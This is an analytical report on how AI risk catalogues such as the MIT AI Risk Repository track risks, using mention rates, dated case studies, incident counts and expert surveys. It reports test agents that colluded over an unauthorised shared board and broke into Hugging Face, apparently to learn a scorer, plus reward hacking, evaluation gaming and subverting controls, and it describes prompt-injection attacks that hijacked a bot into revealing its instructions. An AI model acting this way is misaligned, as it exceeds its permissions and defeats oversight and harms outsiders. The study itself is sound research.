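The paper by Hammond and colleagues covers only one subdomain, multi-agent risks, so it was almost certain to mention them. The Repository's rules normally exclude papers on a single category, so no paper solely about privacy, for example, adds to the privacy rate. Counting a specialist paper for one risk but not for others makes the comparison unfair.

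Without it, the overall rate falls from 6.9% to 5.6%, or 4 of 71. The rate for 2025 falls from 27% to 20%, and the rate among documents added since the category was created falls from 28% to 24%. A single reviewer decision accounts for about a fifth of the overall rate. The finding that some general frameworks now include multi-agent risks still holds, but the percentages rest on little data.

How the team found the documents matters too. All five mentions come from the 39 codable documents that experts recommended, and none come from the 33 documents found by keyword search or by following citations. Age explains some of this difference, because the search took place in April 2024. But experts may also recommend a document because it covers something the Repository lacks, which would make the rate for a new risk higher in the Repository than among published frameworks in general.

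The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues accounts for one of the five mentions of multi-agent risks and one of the two mentions of AI welfare. Two of its authors, Uuk and Peter Slattery, also co-wrote the Repository. The overlap is not improper, and the taxonomy is a genuine publication, but it is weak evidence that people outside the project consider a category important. The only other framework that mentions AI welfare is ten years old.

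### Low rates without neglect

Old documents stay in the denominator forever. The authors of a framework from 2018 could not respond to systems that companies released in 2025, yet their document continues to lower the rate for any risk those systems create. Suppose that every framework added to the Repository from now on mentioned multi-agent risks. After $N$ additions the rate would be

$$\frac{5 + N}{72 + N}$$

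which does not reach 50% until $N$ is 62. The last update added nine documents. At that pace the rate would still be below half after six more updates, even though every new framework had covered the risk. A cumulative mention rate is therefore a bad instrument for following a fast-moving risk, and the rate among the newest documents should be reported next to it.

A document may also leave out a risk because it is outside the document's scope. Slattery and colleagues note that most frameworks are about language models, not agents or systems of many agents. A test for chatbots need not cover what happens when thousands of agents trade with one another. Judging by their titles, 22 of the 72 documents are about language models, generative AI or chatbots, and only one of those 22 mentions multi-agent risks. Four of the other 50 (8%) do.

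Narrow titles therefore explain very little of the low rate. Limited scope may explain more of it, since a title is only a crude guide to scope and an author writing about "AI" in 2022 may have had only single systems in mind. Even so, limited scope can justify an omission in one framework but not across the whole field. If every document is about chatbots, a catalogue built from those documents will miss the rest.

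Coding can also hide mentions, because the team places each entry in only one subdomain. The definition of multi-agent risks overlaps with several others, since it includes cascading failures, collusion between agents, and new security weaknesses. A coder who reads about a malicious instruction spreading from one agent to the next could reasonably file it under security vulnerabilities. If the document has no other entry on interacting agents, the grid shows no mention of multi-agent risks. Entries that the coders could not place don't count towards any subdomain.

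Mistakes in the other direction are also possible, but a new category that overlaps with established ones probably loses more mentions than it gains. Without duplicate coding, the size of the error is hard to estimate. Wrongly marking or missing one document shifts any rate by 1.4 points, which is trivial for unfair discrimination, at 63%, but would be half the published rate for AI welfare.

Finally, authors may leave a risk out because they doubt that it is real. AI welfare is the most likely example, since it depends on whether AI systems could be sentient. According to Slattery and colleagues, some philosophers and consciousness researchers consider AI sentience theoretically feasible. Someone who thinks it very unlikely, or who defines AI risk as harm to people, can omit AI welfare after careful thought, and the grid will have the same blank as if they had overlooked it.

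The category's history makes it less likely that authors missed AI welfare simply because it was new. Meek and colleagues discussed rights for AI systems in 2016, so later authors had years to take up the idea, but most didn't. The Repository appears to hold only three entries on AI welfare, judging by its percentages for the category, which divide into thirds. To learn whether the other authors rejected the subject or never considered it, one would have to read their texts or ask them. Frameworks would be much easier to interpret if they listed the risks their authors considered and left out, with a reason for each.

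### What a high rate can hide

A mention rate counts every framework separately, even though framework authors read and reuse one another's work. Weidinger and her colleagues at DeepMind wrote three of the 72 documents. Their 2021 and 2022 papers cover the same 13 subdomains, and their 2023 paper covers those 13 and two more. These three documents supply a quarter of all mentions of unequal performance across groups. Counting the three as one document lowers the mention rate for that risk from 17% in the recount to 14%.

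Four other authors or organisations each have two documents that continue or resemble each other: Bernd Wirtz and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report team, and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Keeping only the newest document from each of the five series leaves 66 documents. The rate for cyberattacks and weapons then falls from 60% to 58%. The rate for multi-agent risks rises from 6.9% to 7.6% because none of the dropped documents mentions those risks. Obvious repetition therefore has little effect on the mention rates.

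Less obvious repetition could affect mention rates more. Slattery and colleagues classify 20 of the documents as narrative reviews or surveys of existing literature and another 7 as systematic reviews, so more than a third of the collection is reviews of earlier work. If ten reviewers took a risk from the same early paper, the Repository would record ten mentions of one author's idea. The mention rate alone does not show how common this is, but tracing citations from each entry back to its origin would.

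A mention also doesn't show how thoroughly a document covers a risk, because each document adds one to the count regardless of how much it says. For example, Hammond and colleagues wrote an entire report on interacting AI systems, and distinguished agents that fail to coordinate from agents that fight and agents that collude. Anwar and colleagues identified 18 challenges for language models, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary gives multi-agent safety failures as one example among the risks of agentic models.

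For a fast-moving risk, the date of a mention is at least as important as its depth. The subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons has the second-highest rate in the table, but 19 of its 43 mentions date from before 2024. One of these, Weidinger's 2022 paper, classified help with writing code for cyberattacks as an "anticipated" risk rather than an observed one. That was sensible at the time, but an up-to-date description of AI-assisted hacking would be quite different, and the old prediction still counts as full coverage in the mention rate. A risk can therefore appear in most frameworks even if many of them don't describe it accurately.

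### Changes between the first and latest editions

Between August 2024 and December 2025, mention rates rose most, by about ten points each, for disinformation, for inequality and employment, and for competitive dynamics and overreliance. Privacy and governance failure fell five points each. AI welfare went from one document in 41 to two in 72, which looks like a 50% increase only because the rates round to 2% and 3%.

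These figures understate how much the newer additions differ from the older ones, because the latest edition still contains all the documents from the first. A comparison of the original 41 codable documents with the 31 added since then is more informative:

| Subdomain | First 41 documents | Next 31 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 41% | 61% |
| Inequality and decline in employment quality | 34% | 55% |
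| Overreliance and unsafe use | 24% | 45% |
| Compromise of privacy | 61% | 52% |
| Governance failure | 32% | 19% |

The second column does not measure what authors have recently come to worry about. Eight of the 31 additions date from before 2024, and the additions cover an average of 9.3 subdomains, compared with 7.8 for the original documents. That difference alone would raise a typical subdomain's rate by about a fifth. The increases for disinformation, employment and overreliance are much larger, so something else must have contributed, perhaps a change in authors' concerns or the number of government and standards documents that experts recommended. The rate for governance failure fell, against the general trend, but only six of the 31 additions mention it.

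### A procedure for reading a mention rate

The competitive dynamics subdomain is a useful test because its 21% mention rate is low but not tiny, and its history is simpler than that of multi-agent risks. Its category has existed since the first edition.

1. **Split the rate by year, and check when the category was created.** The recount gives 7 of 41 documents before 2024, 5 of 20 in 2024 and 2 of 11 in 2025, or 17%, 25% and 18%. There is no clear trend, and old documents are not what keeps the rate down. If the category had been new, the next task would have been to find out whether anybody had recoded the older documents.
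2. **Remove dependent documents.** Keeping the newest document from each of the five series leaves 14 mentions among 66 documents, which is still 21%. No specialist paper inflates the figure either.
3. **Check the scope.** Of these 66 documents, 20 are about language models, generative AI or chatbots according to their titles, and one of the 20 mentions competitive dynamics. Among the remaining 46, 13 do, or 28%. Scope matters here in a way that it didn't for multi-agent risks, probably because a race between companies is not a property of any one model, and so someone assessing a model has little reason to list it.
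4. **Only then ask about neglect.** A rate of 28% means that most frameworks with a broad title still omit the subject. Whether that is too few depends on how serious the risk is, which the Repository does not record.

The last step needs evidence from outside the frameworks, such as incident reports or expert surveys. Neil Thompson made the same distinction when he told ITPro that the team wanted to notice if everyone focused on one risk while overlooking others "of similar importance". At best, a mention rate shows how often a risk is overlooked, not how important it is. A 28% mention rate for competitive races between developers would be alarmingly low if those races turned out to be a leading cause of serious accidents, but leaving them out would do little harm if they mattered little.

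## How long recent risks took to be catalogued

Telling whether frameworks listed a risk before or after it hurt somebody requires dates, which a mention rate doesn't provide. The relevant dates are when someone first described the risk in public, when it first did documented harm, and when it entered a general framework, the MIT Repository, and a standard, law or developer's own rules. Four risks can be dated this way: prompt injection, multi-agent risks, emotional dependence on chatbots, and AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

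"First" here means the earliest known candidate. An older paper would lengthen a lag, and an older catalogue entry would shorten it.

### Abstract and testable entries

The wording of an entry matters as much as its date. "AI may act against human interests" and "a web page may contain hidden text that makes an assistant send a user's files to a stranger" could both count as early warnings of the same event, but only the second is specific enough for an engineer to test.

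An entry is *testable* if a reader unfamiliar with the risk could use it to build a test and recognise a failure. It must name a kind of system, a behaviour and some circumstances in which the behaviour might occur. An entry without these is *abstract*. Some entries are so abstract that they are hard to categorise. For example, Slattery and colleagues could not code "damage to political and economic institutions" because it was too broad.

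Abstract entries remain valid when the technology changes, and they can prompt researchers to look for specific cases. But it is easy to read a later event into a vague sentence written ten years earlier and credit its author with foresight.

### Prompt injection

Many applications built on language models combine the developer's instructions with the user's text and send both to the model together. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts a conflicting instruction in that text. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the name on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). Riley Goodside had just posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 model, asked to translate a sentence, instead obeyed a command inside it. Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form.

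People exploited the weakness within days. A recruitment startup ran a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten the US president. The AI Incident Database (2022), a public collection of reported AI failures, lists the hijacking. The harm was slight, mostly embarrassment for the startup.

In April 2023, seven months after Willison's post, Hao Sun and colleagues published a safety assessment of Chinese language models that may be the first general framework to include such attacks. It included attacks that replace a model's task with the attacker's or make the model reveal its prompt. The assessment came with test prompts, so the entry was testable from the start.

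OWASP (2023) put prompt injection first in version 1.0 of its list for language-model applications, dated 1 August 2023. That was 323 days after Willison named the attack. A draft that OWASP dated 1 July already separated direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants an instruction in a source the model will read later, such as a web page.

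For most of those 323 days, there was no list to which prompt injection could be added. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, Steve Wilson, a software security executive, wrote the first draft alone over a weekend in spring 2023 because he could find no comprehensive resource. OWASP approved the project in May. More than 100 active contributors then helped cut over 45 proposed vulnerabilities to ten in about three months. They could also consider a vulnerability directly, whereas the Repository's rules generally require that it first appear in a broad survey of AI risks.

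NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, describes both direct and indirect prompt injection. The Repository, released a month later, included prompt-based attacks in its subdomain for AI system security, along with poisoned training data and hardware weaknesses. Its grid of documents does not mark the NIST profile under that subdomain, although the profile discusses prompt injection under information security. The coders may have filed the entry elsewhere, since each entry can go in only one place.

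Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* reports that prompt injection still comes first in OWASP's 2026 revision. Willison had hoped that developers could fix the problem by sending instructions and data to the model separately, as database programmers do, but by April 2023 he considered this extremely difficult and perhaps impossible with the models of the time. The possible damage has also grown, because the bot of 2022 could only post tweets, while an agent with access to someone's email can send their documents to an attacker.

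### Multi-agent risks and the Hugging Face incident

Researchers studied conflict between artificial agents well before language models could act as agents. In February 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind described pairs of agents that learned to collect apples in a simple computer game. The agents learned to attack each other more often when apples were scarce.

Interacting programs had already done harm outside the laboratory. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading programs made the fall worse by selling to one another. Many of these programs followed fixed rules, so it is debatable whether the crash belongs in a history of AI risk.

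The earliest framework that the Repository's coders marked as mentioning multi-agent risks is the April 2024 research agenda by Usman Anwar and colleagues. As the recount of mention rates showed, the coders may never have looked for these risks in older documents, so the first mention could be earlier. The report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues followed in February 2025.

In its December 2024 update, the MIT AI Risk Repository (2024) still had 23 subdomains, none of them for multi-agent risks. The team added one in April 2025, two months after Hammond and colleagues published. The agenda by Anwar and colleagues didn't enter the database until December 2025, twenty months after publication, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025). Both documents were eligible, so the difference probably depended on when somebody recommended each one.

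The subdomain's description is fairly specific. It uses Hammond and colleagues' three categories (failures to coordinate, conflict and collusion), and Slattery and colleagues give examples. Researchers paired a driving model trained on American customs for letting ambulances through with one trained on Indian customs, and the models blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios. Colluding agents might develop hidden communication channels and evade safeguards.

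Practitioners had their own list by December 2025, when OWASP published a separate top ten for applications that use agents. It includes entries on insecure communication between agents and on failures that cascade from one agent to the next. Governments have paid less attention to multi-agent risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository team used a language model to rate AGORA, a collection of AI governance documents, on its coverage of the Repository's categories. Multi-agent risks were among the least covered subdomains, while security vulnerabilities, which include prompt injection, were among the most covered.

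Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, both published reports in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

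This closely resembles what the Repository had described as collusion fifteen months earlier, so the catalogue already included the risk. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, which suggests its staff had considered at least some of the dangers of letting them interact. The isolation failed, and a better list of risks would not necessarily have prevented this failure.

The incident is also hard to place in a single category. Cooperating agents carried out a cyberattack, but METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scorer worked, and nobody had asked them to break into another company to do that. A coder could therefore justify putting the incident under cyberattacks, multi-agent risks or AI systems pursuing their own goals.

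### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In 1966, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled how quickly people became emotionally involved with it, even when they knew it was a simple program.

General frameworks listed the problem decades later, in broad terms that give a developer little to test. The insurer Allianz included it in a 2018 report on AI, which Slattery and colleagues cite for the possibility that people will suffer if artificial companionship replaces human relationships. In 2022, Laura Weidinger and colleagues listed overreliance on human-like systems as an "anticipated" risk.

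In their April 2024 report on AI assistants, Iason Gabriel and colleagues described a specific scenario in which a person in a mental-health crisis seeks therapy from an assistant they have grown attached to, and its bad advice puts them in danger. A developer could write test conversations from that description.

By then, people had died after long conversations with chatbots. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had confided in a chatbot for about six weeks. In February 2024, a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of talking to characters on Character.AI, a companion app. His mother sued the company that October. News reports and lawsuits can't establish how much a chatbot contributed to a death, but they do document alleged harm. The Belgian report appeared 13 months before the testable description.

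The Repository has included emotional dependence since its first edition. The subdomain that covers it, "overreliance and unsafe use", also covers quite different problems, such as trusting AI too much in a medical emergency. Nothing there shows that reports of deaths have made emotional dependence more urgent.

Some newer frameworks start from incidents instead of theory. The MIT AI Risk Repository added two of these in December 2025, one classifying 135 incidents involving chatbots and the other 499 involving generative AI. Both include overreliance. A framework built from incidents is more likely to describe how people come to harm, but it can't include a risk until that risk has harmed someone.

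Developers and legislators acted in late 2025, about two and a half years after the Belgian report. In October, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. A New York law on AI companions took effect in November, and a similar Californian law, Senate Bill 243, followed in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The boy's mother, Megan Garcia, had campaigned for the Californian bill, so the pressure to act came at least partly from bereaved families.

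### AI systems with unintended goals

The idea that a machine might pursue the wrong goal predates most AI research. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want.

Roman Yampolskiy listed the danger in his 2016 taxonomy, which combines two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes: someone's intention, someone's mistake, the environment, or the system itself. One of the eight resulting pathways is a system that becomes dangerous on its own after release. The scheme leaves few gaps, but it doesn't specify any behaviour that a tester could look for. Slattery and colleagues found "cause" too broad to code reliably and eventually replaced it with the entity responsible.

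Researchers were already working on more specific versions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, suggested experiments on *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. That December, OpenAI described a boat-racing program that circled to hit targets for points and never finished the race. Nobody was harmed, but it was a real, repeatable example of reward hacking in a simple system.

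It took longer to find equivalent tests for language models. Researchers began to publish tests of whether these models would scheme against their users in 2024. Drawing on this work, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, divided the danger into seven categories:

- reward hacking
- deception
- evaluation gaming, or changing behaviour to influence a safety test
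- subverting control measures
- sabotaging research
- influence operations
- manipulating successor systems

They split these into 20 subcategories, with signs by which a tester can recognise each one. They then tested 11 models on scenarios based on the taxonomy and detected risky behaviour at rates from about 14% to 73%, depending on the model. These rates don't show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out such behaviour. A low rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, because newer models may do better partly by recognising the test, as Kumarage and colleagues point out. But the results do show that testers can now measure a kind of behaviour that Yampolskiy's taxonomy only named.

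European lawmakers used more abstract language. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a review by Risto Uuk and colleagues, records that Recital 110 of the EU AI Act refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A recital explains a law but creates no duty by itself. However, the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control.

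If METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is right, the danger had serious consequences for outsiders by July 2026. By then it had been in a general framework for ten years and in the Repository for almost two.

### The selection problem

This section covers these four risks because they became important. They are therefore a poor sample for estimating how often catalogues fail, since a risk that surprises people attracts more attention than one everybody expected.

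Suppose that 20 risks turn out to be serious, and that catalogues listed 15 of them in time and missed five. If writers are three times as likely to pick a missed risk as a case study, the expected share of missed risks among their case studies is roughly

$$\frac{5 \times 3}{5 \times 3 + 15 \times 1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

although the true share is only a quarter. Case studies also leave out risks that catalogues ignored and that never amounted to anything. Those omissions did no harm, and some of them saved reviewers' time.

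AI welfare is a useful comparison because the catalogues include it, although it has so far produced no documented harm. The philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed civil rights for robots in 1964. Taylor Meek and colleagues included the subject in their 2016 review, and the Repository has had a category for it since August 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have interests of their own.

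More than fifty years passed between Putnam's article and the review by Meek and colleagues, but this hardly seems a failure of cataloguing, because no AI system of 1980 was a plausible candidate for mistreatment. AI welfare is still an imperfect comparison. There is no agreed way to observe the harm, so a lack of reports is weaker evidence that no harm is occurring than it would be for fraud.

A fairer test would start with an old list and follow every risk on it, whether or not it later caused harm. The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues would suit this because it labels ten risks as anticipated, including fraud, help with writing code for cyberattacks, damage to creative work, and overreliance. A researcher could count how many of the ten have since caused documented harm, then look for serious risks missing from the list, such as prompt injection. The taxonomy came out in June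 2022, three months before Willison's post, and had no category for attacks on the model itself.

### Dates and lags

The table gives the main dates for the four cases and for AI welfare.

| Risk | First description | First documented harm | First general framework | MIT Repository | Standard, law or developer's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | September 2022 | April 2023 | August 2024 | August 2023 (OWASP) |
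| Multi-agent risks | February 2017 | July 2026, or May 2010 if automated trading counts | April 2024 | April 2025 | December 2025 (OWASP) |
| Emotional dependence | 1976 | March 2023 (alleged) | 2018 | August 2024 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Unintended goals | 1960 | July 2026 at the latest | 2016 | August 2024 | July 2024 (EU AI Act) |
| AI welfare | 1964 | None | 2016 | August 2024 | August 2025 (Anthropic) |

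The lags follow from these dates. The last column uses the first testable entry for each risk: Sun and colleagues for prompt injection, Hammond and colleagues for multi-agent risks, Gabriel and colleagues for emotional dependence, and Kumarage and colleagues for unintended goals in language models.

| Risk | Description to framework | Description to Repository | Description to standard, law or rules | Framework compared with harm | Testable entry compared with harm |
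|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 7 months | 23 months | 11 months | 7 months after | 7 months after |
| Multi-agent risks | 7 years | 8 years | 9 years | 27 months before | 17 months before |
| Emotional dependence | 42 years | 48 years | 49 years | 5 years before | 13 months after |
| Unintended goals | 56 years | 64 years | 64 years | At most 10 years before | At most 3 months before |
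| AI welfare | 52 years | 60 years | 61 years | No documented harm | No documented harm |

Prompt injection went from first description to a framework listing far faster than the other three risks, yet it is the only one of the four that did documented harm before any general framework listed it. Unintended goals took the longest to be listed but also came with the most advance warning. The time since first description is therefore a bad measure of neglect when used alone, because it doesn't show how soon a risk can do harm. That can take decades for a risk that philosophers discussed in 1960, but may take less than a week for one that anyone with a keyboard can exploit.

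The choice of starting date also makes a large difference. Leibo's agents played a simple game and had little in common with the systems that attacked Hugging Face. If the count starts in spring 2023, when Auto-GPT and similar programs made agents built on language models popular, multi-agent risks took about one year, not seven, to reach a general framework. If the crash of 2010 counts as the first harm, the framework came 14 years after the first harm instead of 27 months before it.

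Prompt injection, emotional dependence, unintended goals and AI welfare all entered the Repository with its first edition in August 2024, so their lags mostly reflect when the project began. Only the multi-agent case shows how quickly the team adds a new risk. In the four-part lag model, most of that lag was the wait for a general framework, even with the later starting date. The team added the risk only two months after Hammond and colleagues published.

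The differences between these four cases have plausible causes, though four cases are too few to establish a rule. People could work out the danger of unintended goals by reasoning about machines that nobody had built yet, so it entered frameworks early and in abstract terms. Prompt injection depended on how developers built applications around language models, so few people could have described it before those applications existed. Security specialists then catalogued it quickly because they already knew of a comparable attack and were used to publishing ranked lists.

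Emotional dependence is the most worrying case for anyone who uses a catalogue as a checklist. General frameworks listed it years before the first reported death, but included the specific scenario only afterwards. Weizenbaum had noticed people becoming attached to a program that ran on a 1960s mainframe. By 2023, chatbots could hold a convincing conversation for weeks, and millions of people had one on their phones. The frameworks' description still fitted, so it didn't prompt anyone to revise the entry.

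## Comparing catalogue coverage with other evidence

A mention rate can't show whether a risk gets less attention than its importance warrants. Incident reports and expert judgements of severity give some idea of that importance. Laws, research papers and company documents show whether anyone else is paying attention to a risk that the frameworks leave out. All these sources have biases, and for several risks they support opposite conclusions.

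### Reported incidents

Members of the public and specialists send reports of AI failures to the AI Incident Database. Simon Mylius, a researcher in the MIT group, developed an automatic way of sorting these reports into the Repository's categories, using a language model. One set of results, which the AI Incident Database publishes, covers 988 incidents. The largest subdomains are:

- lack of capability or robustness, with 253 incidents (26%)
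- fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, with 193 (20%)
- unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, with 115 (12%)
- false or misleading information, with 105 (11%)
- disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, with 84 (9%)

Together these make up 76% of the incidents but only 29% of framework mentions, where each subdomain a framework covers counts as one mention.

If every incident has a subdomain, subtraction gives the counts for some of the smaller ones. Fraud and disinformation account for 277 of the 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, which leaves six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Capability failures account for 253 of the 261 incidents under AI system safety, which leaves eight for AI systems pursuing their own goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency and AI welfare combined. The eight subdomains on human-computer interaction and on socioeconomic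 and environmental harm have at most 40 incidents between them. Multi-agent risks have no count because this version uses the older list of 23 subdomains.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses the same reports and shows a similar pattern in a larger set. Fraud accounts for 329 of its 426 incidents involving malicious actors. The mix of incidents has also changed quickly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of capability failures has fallen every year since 2021, and that systems that generate video, voice or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

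The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that reporting is voluntary, that reports vary in quality and detail, and that some sampling bias is inevitable. A faked video of a celebrity is easy to notice and document, but a company that loses money to a scam email may never learn that a language model wrote it. A trivial error and a fatal one also count equally in the totals. The tracker rates severity, but the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* does not claim that the same level is equally bad for different kinds of harm, so the sum of the ratings would not be meaningful.

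### Expert judgements of severity

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIT group's survey of 272 experts. The survey used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

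For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Expected severity is the average level, weighted by the points. An expert who gave 30 points to level 3, 50 to level 4 and 20 to level 5 would have an expected severity of

$$0.3 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 5 = 3.9$$

These are the five highest-rated risks if organisations and governments add no new safeguards:

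| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) |

The order within this table means very little, because the severity scores differ by at most 0.05 and the intervals overlap.

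Experts rated severity only for subjects they said they knew, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who specialise in a danger may rate it higher than others would. To avoid this problem, a separate question asked all the experts to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics, which the specialists had rated among the most severe risks, wasn't in the top five. Overreliance ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth in severity.

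Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. They also cite research showing that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. They say the panel's estimates broadly agree with those on forecasting platforms, but only to within a factor of ten, so a 20% chance of catastrophe might be nearer 2%. The ranking may be more reliable than the percentages, provided the exaggeration is similar for every risk.

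The severity scale is another problem. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, experts were to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A risk with one plausible route to disaster can therefore outrank a risk that does moderate damage in many ways. The scale lists ten kinds of harm, but none covers harm to AI systems themselves, and several experts said this made AI welfare hard to rate. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and caution against taking its low ratings to mean that experts consider it unimportant.

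### Laws and policies

A law may deal with a risk that the frameworks neglect. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), the MIT group and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorted over 1,000 documents from the AGORA collection by risk, industry, legislative status and other features.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* lists the subdomains that the most and the fewest AGORA documents cover. The five with the most coverage are AI system security, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. The least covered are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort, power centralisation and environmental harm. (The map gives environmental harm the number of a misinformation subdomain, so its place on the list is uncertain. The ranking may also predate the expansion to over 1,000 documents.)

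Governance failure probably ranks high because almost any document that sets up an inspector or a reporting duty is a response to weak oversight. Power centralisation may rank low partly because AGORA collects AI documents, and so would leave out a competition law that applies to AI companies without mentioning AI. A count of documents also does not measure their legal force, since a binding statute and a voluntary standard each add one.

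### Research and company documents

Companies and researchers can work on a risk without writing a framework. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) looked for two risks that they believe the AI industry has neglected: *deskilling*, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI, and addiction to chatbots. They searched for keywords in technical reports and similar documents from 2022 to 2025 for seven series of models, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Discrimination was a main concern throughout, and cybersecurity and weapons received more attention in the last two years. Deskilling and addiction received distinctly less attention.

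They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten concerned effects on users' thinking or mental health. Two of the papers they found were about addiction and none was about deskilling.

A third of frameworks mention overreliance, the Repository's nearest category, so catalogues can include a risk that technical researchers hardly study. But the conferences in the search are mostly for people who build models. Chalkidis and Søgaard say the two risks have received considerable attention in the media and elsewhere in academia, and psychologists may publish work on them in journals outside the search. A keyword search also misses papers that use different words. The result therefore shows that one influential community has neglected the risks, not that researchers in general have.

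Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the gap, while admitting that the list rests largely on their own perception:

- Regulation obliges companies to deal with some other harms first.
- Companies have little commercial reason to encourage people to use their products less.
- Slow psychological harm is harder to identify than an offensive image.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress.
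- Academic researchers tend to follow the industry's priorities.

Several of these would apply to any harm that builds up over months of use, so they could help explain why developers' safety tests were slow to cover emotional dependence.

Divisions among researchers may also influence which risks receive attention. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety, collected up to July 2025. Ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and on harms AI already causes, while safety researchers mainly tried to anticipate dangers from what AI systems could do. Both worried about transparency and inadequate governance.

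Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper dealt with the other field, and they classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". They describe disengagement as deliberate, but a paper got the lowest score if it never mentioned the other field, and a narrow technical paper might have no reason to. The figure shows that the two groups work separately, but not that they are hostile to each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that issues may "fall through the cracks" when groups divide up the work and each leaves those issues to the other.

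### The measures side by side

In April 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative released a tool that shows risks, incidents and governance documents together for each subdomain (*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, 2026). The table below adds the experts' rankings. It includes the 19 subdomains that have their own incident share, appear in the expert or policy lists, or raise a particular question about emerging risks. A dash means the risk is outside the top five or, for policy, in neither list of five.

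| Subdomain | Mention rate | Share of incidents | Severity rank | Concern rank | Policy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 12% | – | – | – |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 0.6% | 1st–3rd | 1st | – |
| Compromise of privacy | 56% | At most 8% | – | – | Top five |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 26% | – | – | Top five |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 51% | 9% | – | 3rd | – |
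| Power centralisation | 41% | At most 4% | 4th | 2nd | Bottom five |
| Environmental harm | 38% | At most 4% | – | – | Bottom five (uncertain) |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 11% | 5th | – | – |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 37% | 20% | – | – | – |
| AI system security | 34% | At most 8% | – | – | Top five |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | At most 4% | 20th | 8th | – |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | At most 4% | – | – | Bottom five |
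| Lack of transparency | 30% | Under 1% | – | – | Top five |
| Governance failure | 27% | At most 4% | – | – | Top five |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | Under 1% | 1st–3rd | 4th–5th | – |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | At most 4% | 1st–3rd | – | – |
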